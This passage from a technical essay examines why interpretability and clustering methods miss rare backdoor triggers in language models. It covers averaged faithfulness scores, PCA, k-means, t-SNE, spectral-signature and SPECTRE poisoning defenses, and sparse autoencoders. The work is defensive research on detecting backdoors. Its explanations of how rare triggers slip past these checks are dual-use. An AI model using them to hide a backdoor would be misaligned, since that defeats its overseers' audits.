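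Here e is the connection and s is the score on the task. KL divergence also avoids the problem because it is never negative.

Averaging absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it still dilutes rare large effects. In the running example, the mean absolute effect is 0.083 nats for the backdoor's component and 0.080 for an idle component, because noise no longer averages to zero. The maximum of the signed effects can also miss the backdoor. If removing the backdoor's component lowers the measure by 6 nats, the largest positive effect in its row is noise, and the trigger's effect appears only in the minimum.

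Mueller and Geiger's benchmark has two scores because researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes. One score rewards finding components that help the model do the task, and the other rewards finding components with any strong effect, including harmful ones. Someone looking for a backdoor needs the second score. Even with that score, a circuit whose m is 1 nat too high on half of the prompts and 1 nat too low on the rest gets a perfect ratio if m is averaged over prompts first.

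### The worst cases of three published circuits

The numbers so far are invented. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the tails of real distributions by searching for the inputs on which each of three circuits from the research literature differed most from the full model.

Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 small. In indirect object identification, the model reads text such as "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and should answer "Tiffany". In the greater-than task, it reads that a dispute lasted from 1694 to 16__ and should complete the second year with a number above 94. The third circuit is in a four-layer model that completes docstrings, the descriptions inside Python functions, by naming the next parameter.

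To isolate a circuit, they ran the model on a clean prompt and replaced every contribution from outside the circuit with the corresponding one from a run on a corrupted prompt (a method called resample ablation). They then computed the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. They later repeated the evaluation with the more restricted pairings on which researchers had originally found the circuits. In the indirect-object task, for example, both prompts in a pair mention the same place and gift.

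| KL divergence, in nats | Mean, any pairing | Maximum, any pairing | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

On the worst indirect-object pair, which involved a basketball, the model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Of the ten worst pairs, four involved a basketball and six a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight possible gifts. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by gift, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces in the highest percentiles. They suggest that components outside the circuit may be inactive in normal contexts and activate for romantic objects. That would be a harmless rare mechanism, but they didn't look for the components responsible, and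 it wouldn't explain the basketball pairs.

The corrupted prompt also matters. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one corrupted prompt, whose function had a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit output "file", which did not appear in the clean prompt. Five of the ten worst indirect-object pairs also shared a corrupted prompt. If a pipeline recorded only the clean prompt, its users would attribute these failures to the wrong input.

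A large maximum can be benign, as it was for the greater-than circuit. In its worst pairs, the clean year had a high ending, such as 94, and the corrupted year ended in 01. Few answers are valid after 94 and nearly all are valid after 01, so the two runs naturally have very different distributions. In all ten of the worst cases, the circuit's top answer still matched the model's.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing the prompts freely is fair. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it, arguing that changing the place or the gift should do no harm because the published account of the indirect-object circuit doesn't depend on either. Mueller and Geiger's benchmark instead fixes one replacement prompt for each input, on the grounds that the replacement largely defines the task. If the replacement prompt swaps a name for a random one, for instance, the task becomes choosing the right person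 over a random name.

The matched pairs remove the main objection and mostly settle the question for a search for rare failures. Matching reduces the mean for indirect objects by a factor of nearly nine, but the maximum falls only from 14.64 to 8.83. The new maximum is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean and more than twice the 99.9th percentile of 3.85. On one of the worst matched prompts, in which Jacob gave a necklace to someone, the circuit predicted "Jacob" with great confidence, while the model predicted "Stephen". The greater-than circuit, by contrast, does well throughout once the pairs match.

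### How many samples a percentile needs

A percentile computed from a sample may be lower than the true one. The same paper derives a bound that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. To bound the true p-th percentile from above, draw n independent samples, choose a safety margin ε, and take the value at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ when the samples are in order from smallest to largest. Each sample has a probability p of falling below the true percentile. The chosen value is too low only if at least ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ samples fall there, so the chance that the bound holds comes from the binomial distribution:

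P(bound holds) = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1)

Bounding the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence requires 31,236 samples, and the bound is the sixteenth-largest value. About 31 samples should lie above the true percentile, and the bound fails only if 15 or fewer do. The 99th percentile requires only 1,049 samples for a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence.

Even a perfect bound on the 99.9th percentile puts no limit on the remaining 0.1% of inputs, which is twice the share that triggers the running example's backdoor. If the bound is the sample's maximum, the required sample size follows the same rule as for drawing a trigger at least once, so covering the 99.95th percentile with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 samples.

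The bound also requires independent samples, and a million pairs made from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts are not independent. Each clean prompt appears in 1,000 pairs, so one unusual prompt affects all 1,000. A trigger that appears in 0.05% of clean prompts would be missing from all million pairs about 61% of the time. Because of this dependence, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count the million pairs as only 1,000 samples when they apply the bound. They acknowledge that this count is conservative. With a margin of 0.005, the bound then gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.

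### Circuits that differ from input to input

Averaging also relies on the assumption that the model handles all inputs in a dataset the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that standard methods score each connection on each example, average the scores and return one circuit, without checking this assumption.

To test what happens when inputs don't share a mechanism, researchers mixed two tasks in equal parts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the dedicated circuits. Almost all of its connections were also in one or both of those circuits. It combined two separate mechanisms, which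 could not be detected from its high faithfulness scores.

With a cruder estimate of the effects, the circuit for the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes, so averaging had mostly lost a mechanism that half of the prompts used. Rai and colleagues also tried other proportions, but the smallest was 10%, which is 200 times the trigger rate in the running example. They expect a mechanism that few examples use to be only partly recovered.

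Real datasets may contain such mixtures unintentionally. Rai and colleagues made variants of four standard tasks, such as by changing the word order or the number of people, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends a separate search for each template.

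Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt can show how the mechanism differs between prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts that the model should complete with the indirect object. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two clusters, according to which of the two people the sentence mentions first. In Pythia-160M, they split by wording. One attention head in GPT-2 small moves the right name to the output in both clusters, but the signals that direct it point in partly opposite directions. A table with one effect per head would show that this head matters in both clusters, but not that it works differently in each.

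How much circuits vary across prompts depends heavily on the size of the components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, took the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured what share also appeared in at least half of the other prompts' circuits. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP layers but 3.9% for single neurons. A backdoor may therefore be inside a large component that belongs to every prompt's circuit. Circuits made of neurons look unusual for nearly every prompt, so an unusual one is weak evidence of a backdoor.

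There is also good evidence that circuits with different connections can work the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests were able to detect a real difference in small transformers that had learned two separate rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different connections aren't enough to show different mechanisms, and that researchers need to run each circuit on the other group's inputs. Rai and colleagues ran that test, so their seven pairs that failed in both directions are much stronger evidence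 than a difference in connections would be.

Some of this variation is sampling noise. When Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset and repeated the search, two of the resulting circuits shared, on average, 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. They recommend reporting this overlap over at least 100 redraws and tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

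That is good advice for describing common behavior, but the remedies can make a search for backdoors worse. Méloux and colleagues suggest favoring components whose effects vary little, or replacing the mean with a more robust statistic. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that most runs select. A rare mechanism's effect varies more than almost any other in the model, and its median is about zero. If only one prompt in the sample contains the trigger, a resample of the same size, drawn with replacement, omits it 37% of the time. Filtering for stability would therefore tend to remove the backdoors.

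A better response is to split the inputs before averaging. Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar patterns of effects and find a circuit for each group. This grouping cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. Within a task, it separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions, although the resulting circuits showed a clear division in only four. For subtler differences, it was not consistently better than grouping prompts at random.

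Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, group inputs by whether an explanation holds for them. They swap activations between two prompts, check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts, and look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs pass in both directions. One explanation, of how Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city, passed only 14.3% of tests overall, which hid the fact that it passed about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones.

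The inputs left outside the groups are the interesting ones in a search for rare mechanisms. The method looks for large groups, so a handful of triggered prompts would probably be left out, along with every other failure.

### What to store for each component

A pipeline doesn't have to choose one statistic. For each component, it can store:

- the number of inputs, the mean effect, the mean absolute effect and the standard deviation;
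- the ten largest positive and ten largest negative effects, each with the identity of the prompt and of any replacement prompt;
- the same figures for each known group of inputs, such as a template or a language.

Excluding the groups, the lists for 1,000 components hold 20,000 effects, or 0.2% of the 10 million in the running example. Anyone can use the lists to compute the maximum, the minimum, the tail mean and, with 10,000 prompts, every percentile from the 99.9th up. Deciding which of the listed effects deserve a reviewer's time is a separate problem.

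The pipeline can update the lists as it runs, so it never needs to hold the whole table. It can also merge lists from different machines exactly, whereas it can't calculate the 99.9th percentile of two combined batches from the 99.9th percentile of each.

Keeping a separate list for each group of inputs prevents one group's large effects from crowding out another's. If a component often has effects of 7 nats on computer code, ten of those will fill its overall list and push out a 6-nat effect on a customer's email. That effect would come first in a list for emails alone.

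Recording which prompts produced the effects is as important as recording the sizes of the effects. If a summary includes only a maximum of 6 nats, a researcher can't rerun the intervention on the prompt that produced it, try another replacement, or remove words from the prompt until the effect disappears.

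## Reducing dimensions and clustering

Lists of each component's largest effects still leave a reader with thousands of rows, so most pipelines compress further. They project the data onto a few dimensions, or sort it into clusters and describe each cluster. The data may be the table of effects or the activations themselves, with each prompt as a point in a high-dimensional space. The method keeps whatever accounts for most of the total variation. Ten points among 100,000 contribute little to that total, even if they are far from the rest.

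### How rarity shrinks variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. These directions are called principal components, and a pipeline keeps only the first few. Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same directions when the data has a mean of zero.

Suppose a trigger shifts a prompt's activations by a fixed vector d, and a share e of the prompts contains it. If ordinary prompts average μ, triggered ones average μ + d, and the whole set averages μ + ed. The ordinary average is then e|d| from the overall mean, and the triggered average is (1 − e)|d| from it. Weighting the squared distances by the size of each group gives the variance that the trigger adds along d:

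(1 − e) · e²|d|² + e · (1 − e)²|d|² = e(1 − e)|d|²

Suppose |d|² is 400, so the trigger moves a prompt by 20 units, and ordinary noise has a variance of 1 along d. The shift is then 20 standard deviations, which would be obvious in a plot of the prompts along d. Suppose also that an ordinary property, such as the language of the text, produces a variance of 50 in another direction.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Variance the trigger adds | Total variance along d |
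|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 101 |
| 14.3% | 49 | 50 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 1.4 |

When half the examples contain the trigger, the trigger's direction is the first principal component. Below a share of about 14%, it is no longer first. At one in a thousand, it ranks below every ordinary direction with a variance above 1.4, and a large model could have hundreds of those. PCA can therefore find the trigger in a balanced test set but miss it in a real search, where the trigger is rare. In some sleeper agents the first principal component did mark the trigger, but researchers had chosen the data to include both triggered and untriggered questions.

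The same thing happens in the running example if each prompt is a point with 1,000 coordinates, one for each component's effect. The backdoor moves one coordinate by 6 nats on 0.05% of prompts, which adds 0.018 to that coordinate's noise variance of 0.010. The busy component has a standard deviation of 0.25 nats, so its variance is 0.0625 and it ranks higher. The backdoor's coordinate would match it only if the trigger appeared in about 15 of the 10,000 prompts instead of five.

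A model may also represent a rare feature weakly, which makes d small. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two features of its input, one easy and one hard. The network learned both well enough to classify new inputs perfectly. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little sign of the hard one. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a feature's frequency also affects how strongly a network represents it. So variance is a poor guide to what a model uses, even for features that matter on every input.

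### Ten unusual points in a clustering algorithm

K-means clustering searches for k centers that minimize the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest center. For example, a dataset might have 100,000 ordinary points around a single center, with a variance of 1 in every direction, and ten triggered points at a squared distance of 400 from that center. If the ten are assigned to the large cluster, its center barely moves and the sum rises by about 10 × 400 = 4,000.

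Placing a second center on the ten triggered points would remove that 4,000 from the sum. The algorithm could instead split the ordinary cluster in half. The halves of a bell curve with a variance of 1 have means of ±√(2/π), or about ±0.8, so giving each half its own center lowers the average squared distance by 2/π, or about 0.64, and the sum over 100,000 points by about 64,000. The best solution therefore splits the ordinary cluster, which has no real division in it, and leaves the triggered points in one of the halves.

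The triggered group would need about 160 points before giving it its own center reduced the squared error more than splitting the ordinary cluster. Allowing more clusters also helps, because each further split involves fewer points. Splitting a cluster of about 6,000 points reduces the error by only 4,000, so the ten triggered points might get their own center once there are somewhat more than 16 centers. These figures assume that the data spreads equally in all directions. If the ordinary cluster has a variance of 50 in one direction, the first split along that direction reduces the error by 3.2 million, and it would take many more clusters before the triggered points got their own center.

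A similar problem arises when pipelines cluster components instead of prompts. Lampinen and colleagues found that even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more strongly to the easy one. An analyst might therefore group them with units that encode only the easy feature. A component that drives a backdoor and also has ordinary functions could likewise end up in a cluster whose description mentions only those functions.

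K-center clustering minimizes the largest distance from any point to its nearest center, so the number of points in a group doesn't matter. A common procedure starts with one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen. If the ordinary points lie within a few units of their center, the next choice is one of the triggered points, 20 units away, even if there is only one. The procedure would also select a distant point produced by a garbled prompt or a failed measurement. If 50 such faulty points were scattered farther out, it would choose all of them before any triggered point. K-center is therefore useful only when the review budget is large enough to include the faulty points.

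People often inspect clusters on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which are designed to keep neighboring points together. These maps are poor tools for finding outliers. T-SNE adjusts the scale of distance around each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbors, even one that is far from everything. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE map can't show one point as extremely far from all the others. In the paper's experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. The paper also shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, so data with almost no clustering can produce a map with crisp clusters. The proofs don't cover UMAP, but the paper cites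 a 2023 study of single-cell data by Chari and Pachter in which both methods distorted distances and often misrepresented neighborhoods. Small changes in the data can also affect the results. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) tested popular methods, including clustering, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, on tabular data and found that the results were often unstable. Any interesting group on such a map should therefore be checked against distances in the original space.

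### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

One way to check a projection is to put the simplified activations back into the model and see whether its answers change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues did this on familiar inputs and then on unfamiliar ones in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024).

They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ), with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The test was to predict a closing bracket whose partner was at least 10 positions earlier, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open.

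The second layer's only attention head did this search. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can look at, then attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. In the trained models, keys and queries seemed to encode nesting depth, so the head could find an open bracket at the same depth as the current position.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the key and query vectors using a sample of 1,000 training sequences. In one version they used SVD to project the vectors onto a few leading directions. In another they ran k-means and replaced each vector with the nearest cluster center. They then compared the simplified models with the originals on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, sequences with new patterns, and sequences with deeper nesting.

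With four of the 32 dimensions, the projected model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the projected model often gave different answers. Clustering produced a similar gap between familiar and new patterns.

The simplified models apparently kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the finer information about exact depth, which familiar sequences rarely required. One of the leading directions encoded whether the depth was odd or even, and when a simplified model attended to the wrong position, that position was usually an even number of places from the right one. A version with eight dimensions also failed on some sequences at depths 11 and 12 that the original model handled correctly.

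One simplification made the model look better than it was. Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's spread of attention with attention to the single best match, a change that didn't depend on any sample of data. The simplified model closely matched the original except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. In some of its failures, the original attended most to the correct bracket but gave too much weight to others, a weakness that an analyst studying only the simplified model would have missed.

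Friedman and colleagues also tested four-layer models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions, then had them complete more deeply nested Java functions and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The researchers projected the keys and queries of one head at a time and measured agreement with the original model, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher for Java than for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

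The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function than for spaces and keywords. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The head appeared to be an induction head, which copies text by finding an earlier occurrence of it.

None of these models had a backdoor, and the unfamiliar inputs came in whole test sets, whereas a trigger may appear in a few prompts among thousands. The experiments therefore don't measure how often a projection erases a backdoor. They do show that near-perfect agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about other inputs. A backdoor is likely to be a harder case than new bracket patterns, because the original model handled those patterns with the same mechanism it used on familiar ones, while a backdoor may use a direction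 that ordinary prompts barely activate. If the sample used to fit the projection has no triggered prompts, that direction will have little variance and the projection will probably drop it.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification on a wider range of data might reduce the gap in some cases. But they also point out that a feature can be in the data and still account for little of the variance. Their models were small, and they simplified only one part at a time, so simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors.

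### Finding poisoned examples with PCA

PCA can find a backdoor when the trigger is common enough in the data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used it to remove poisoned examples from the training data of image classifiers. Their dataset, CIFAR-10, has 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. In a typical attack, someone adds a colored pixel to some pictures of planes and labels them as birds. A classifier trained on this data works normally on clean images but usually calls a plane with that pixel a bird.

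Their defense has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data, and record a late layer's activations for all images with a given label.
2. Subtract the mean activation and find the direction of greatest variance.
3. Score each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

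They added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of a class. In most cases the defense removed nearly all of them. In the worst of their main results it left 57 of 250, but the retrained classifier responded to the trigger only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for one trained on clean data. The defense also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class, even though this increased the ordinary variation within the class.

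Tran and colleagues prove that the leading direction separates the two groups if

|d|² ≥ 6σ²/e

Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. In the worked example σ² is 50, so at a share of one in a thousand, |d|² would have to be 300,000, a shift of about 550 units instead of 20. The condition is sufficient for PCA to succeed but not necessary. The shift it requires grows quickly as the trigger gets rarer.

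One argument for expecting large shifts is that the trigger alone is enough to determine the label, so training should amplify it. This is in tension with evidence that networks represent rare features weakly. Later results suggest that the amplification is often too small for PCA to detect. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the direction separating poisoned images from clean ones commonly has low variance, and that the PCA defense failed under most of the attacks they tried.

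One attack used a single pixel as the trigger and 125 poisoned images, or 2.5% of the class. Without any defense, the classifier responded to the trigger 63% of the time. After the PCA defense, it did so 83% of the time, because the defense had removed clean images instead of poisoned ones. K-means with two clusters also failed. Even with 500 poisoned images, and with help in choosing which cluster to remove images from, the retrained classifier responded to the trigger 82% of the time.

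### Whitening, and why it has to be robust

Hayase and colleagues' method, SPECTRE, whitens the data before searching it, which means rescaling it so that ordinary points have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the worked example, this reduces the ordinary direction's variance from 50 to 1. The trigger's direction stays at 1.4, so it becomes the first principal component even at a share of one in a thousand.

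Nobody knows which points are ordinary, and whitening with the variation of the whole dataset gives every direction a variance of exactly 1, including the trigger's, so PCA can't pick it out. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which limits how much a small share of unusual points can distort the measured variation. The table shows how many poisoned images the method removed with each kind of whitening, with everything else unchanged.

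| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels, one per image | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two wave patterns, one per image | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Altered images with correct labels | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening sometimes does nearly as well, as in the last row, but it can fail completely. Some attacks divide the poisoned images into groups with different marks, then combine the marks at test time. This spreads the signal over several directions, so SPECTRE doesn't rely on the leading one alone. Its score combines a point's total squared distance from the mean with extra weight for the leading directions. In a two-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, scoring by total distance left 69 of them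 in the data, the leading direction alone left 97, and the combined score left 30.

Whitening needs many more points than dimensions. With n points in D dimensions, random noise with a variance of 1 has a measured variance of about (1 + √(D/n))² in some direction. For 10,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions this is 2.7, so the trigger's variance of 1.4 would not stand out. With 100 dimensions it is only 1.2. The theory behind the robust estimator requires even more points, a number that grows with D²/e², although SPECTRE worked with far fewer in practice.

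Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 dimensions and about 5,000 images per class, so they first reduced the dimensions with SVD. Keeping too few directions may lose the one that separates the poisoned images, while keeping too many adds directions in which clean images have extreme values that distort the estimate. No fixed number of directions worked for every attack. In its worst case, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images with 20 directions and 4% with 100. Hayase and colleagues therefore tried many numbers and chose the one that gave the highest average outlier score after whitening. With this method, SPECTRE removed 87% of the poisoned images in its worst case.

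These strong results come from a much easier setting than a search for an unknown trigger in a language model. The defender has the poisoned training data and assumes what fraction of it is poisoned. The defender also searches within one class, where 125 images are 2.5% of the data instead of 0.25%. Prompts for a language model don't come in such classes, so a team would have to group them some other way, such as by source or by the model's answer. The smallest poisoned share in the paper's main results is about 1.2%, roughly 25 times the trigger rate in the running example. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies Tran and colleagues' method to models of computer code, and reports attacks that always succeed even when only 1% of the data is poisoned.

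Robust whitening is still worth trying on a table of effects. It divides each component's effects by a robust estimate of their ordinary spread. In the running example, this reduces the busy component's variance to about 1, while the backdoor's component has a variance of 2.8 because its five large effects are each 60 times the noise. With 10,000 prompts and 1,000 components, noise alone would give the top principal component a variance of only about 1.7, so the backdoor would come first. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would give both components a variance of 1. The calculation assumes that ordinary effects follow a bell curve. If many components have occasional large effects for harmless reasons, they will also stand out after whitening.

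### Sampling across the space instead of by frequency

Another approach is to change which points enter the analysis. Biologists who measure gene activity in hundreds of thousands of single cells have a similar problem, since a random sample consists mostly of common cell types and may miss rare ones.

*Geometric Sketching Compactly Summarizes the Single-Cell Transcriptomic Landscape* (Hie, Cho and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that samples evenly across the space. It covers the data with equal-sized boxes and draws the same number of cells from each occupied box, whether the box holds one cell or 1,000. In an example from MIT News' *New approach could accelerate efforts to catalog vast numbers of cells*, the resulting sample, or sketch, has 10 cells from a cluster of 100 and eight from a cluster of 10.

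Hie and colleagues drew a sketch of 20,000 cells from about 255,000 cells of umbilical cord blood. Clustering the sketch revealed a rare group of inflammatory immune cells, which they confirmed in the laboratory, but clustering the full dataset or a random sample did not. *Sphetcher* (Do, Elbassioni and Canzar, 2020) found a similar group with a method closer to k-center, which covers the data with spheres of the smallest possible radius. Clustering a smaller dataset can therefore reveal a rare group that clustering the full one misses.

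The method relies on rare and common cell types filling similar volumes, as MIT News explains. This may not be true of prompts. If a trigger produces nearly the same activation every time, all the triggered prompts may fall into one box and contribute only one point to the sketch, which is too few to form a cluster. If they share that box with ordinary prompts, the sampled point will probably come from an ordinary prompt.

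Boxes also work poorly in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Almost every point can end up in its own box, and sampling evenly across boxes then becomes random sampling. Biologists usually reduce the dimensions first. In *SKIM*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave every sketching method they compared the same 50 principal components. If PCA has removed a trigger's direction, the sketch can't restore it. A team would do better to sketch the whitened data, or to run a separate sketch on the directions that PCA would discard.

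A sketch, like a stratified sample, distorts the proportions of different groups. *Benchmarking sketching methods on spatial transcriptomics data* illustrates this for cell types. A pipeline should therefore record how many original prompts each sampled prompt represents.

Like k-center, these methods keep useless outliers. Do and colleagues tested sketches of data on developing muscle cells. Some cells in the data looked fully mature on the day the experiment began, most likely because of measurement noise. Such outliers appeared in all eight geometric sketches and in two of the eight made with spheres. Bai and colleagues also report that methods designed to cover the whole space select too many cells at its edges, including abnormal ones.

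To address this, they train a network to reconstruct each cell's gene activity and track the error for each cell during training. They argue that this error follows a stable pattern for rare but genuine cells and an unstable one for abnormal cells, so they remove cells with unstable errors before sampling. Their sketches generally gave better results than four earlier methods on tasks such as labeling cell types. But most of those tasks measure average performance, and this kind of filter could remove a lone triggered prompt as abnormal.

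*Discovery of rare cells from voluminous single cell expression data* avoids clustering because it tends to miss small groups. It uses random projections to assign cells to buckets, so similar cells tend to share a bucket, and scores a cell as rare if its buckets contain few others. Every cell gets a score, even one that belongs to no visible group, but a faulty measurement can score as high as a truly rare cell.

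Measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so biologists can't repeat the measurement to tell the two apart. Language model researchers can rerun the prompt, or put the unusual phrase in a different prompt to see whether the same activation recurs.

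## Compressing activations into learned features

PCA describes every activation with the same few directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features, and describes each activation with only the few that apply to it. A rare mechanism can in principle have its own feature, which stays at zero on ordinary text and stands out when it becomes active, but standard training favors features that are active often.

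### How a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE's encoder converts an activation x into a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength fᵢ by the direction dᵢ of its feature and adds up the results, along with a fixed vector b, to approximate the original activation:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a loss small on average over many tokens. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, write the standard loss as

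loss(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that either constraint is used because text as a whole covers a vast number of concepts, but any one sentence contains few of them. The resulting features often correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers.

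Training minimizes an average over tokens, so a feature's benefit depends on how often it is active. Suppose, as in the PCA example, that a trigger shifts an activation by 20 units. Without a feature for the trigger, the SAE's squared error on that token rises by up to 400. In the running example, 0.05% of prompts contain the trigger. If each prompt has 500 tokens and the shift appears at only one of them, it affects one token in a million, and a feature for it would lower the average error by up to 0.0004. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, with a shift of only 2 units, would lower the average by up to 0.04, or 100 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training will favor the common one. The sparsity penalty does little to discourage a trigger feature, because the feature would add to the penalty only on triggered tokens.

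Rare features also take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over inputs multiplies the update to a feature's direction by the share of inputs on which the feature is active. Under plain gradient descent, a feature active on one token in a million would take 10,000 times as long to learn as one active on 1% of tokens. Many SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter. In a simplified setting, the rarer feature would still take at least 100 times as long with Adam, because Adam reduces the gap to no less than its square root.

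Average scores can't show whether an SAE has missed a rare feature, and they are unreliable even for common ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one type of SAE captured 89% of the variance in artificial data with known features, but that the average similarity between a true feature and the closest learned one was only 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the source of the artificial data, reports a similar mismatch between reconstruction and feature recovery. Some SAEs with a more flexible encoder improved their reconstructions by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features.

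### Larger dictionaries

The obvious remedy is a bigger dictionary. Muhamed and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which found features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. The study suggested that an SAE might need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, an SAE would need about a million features to capture the trigger in the running example.

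Researchers who design tests for SAEs treat an SAE's size as a fairly hard limit on how many features it can learn. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs with 4,096 features on artificial data that has 16,384, and assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096 and miss the other 12,288.

More features can also make an SAE harder to interpret. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied SAEs for vision models. They matched features to labels that people had given to images, then changed one attribute of an image, such as a bird's belly from solid to striped, to see whether the matching features responded. Features in larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the change, so they recommend moderate sizes. A larger dictionary also provides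 more chances for a coincidental match, which they correct for by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. Searching 100,000 features for the one that best fits a handful of triggered prompts carries the same risk of a coincidental match.

### Training for rare concepts

Muhamed and colleagues train specialized SAEs by changing the training data rather than enlarging the dictionary. They start with a small set of examples from a subject of interest, use a search model to find similar passages in a large body of text, and continue training a general SAE on those passages. Concepts that are rare overall are then common enough in the training data that learning them reduces the average error.

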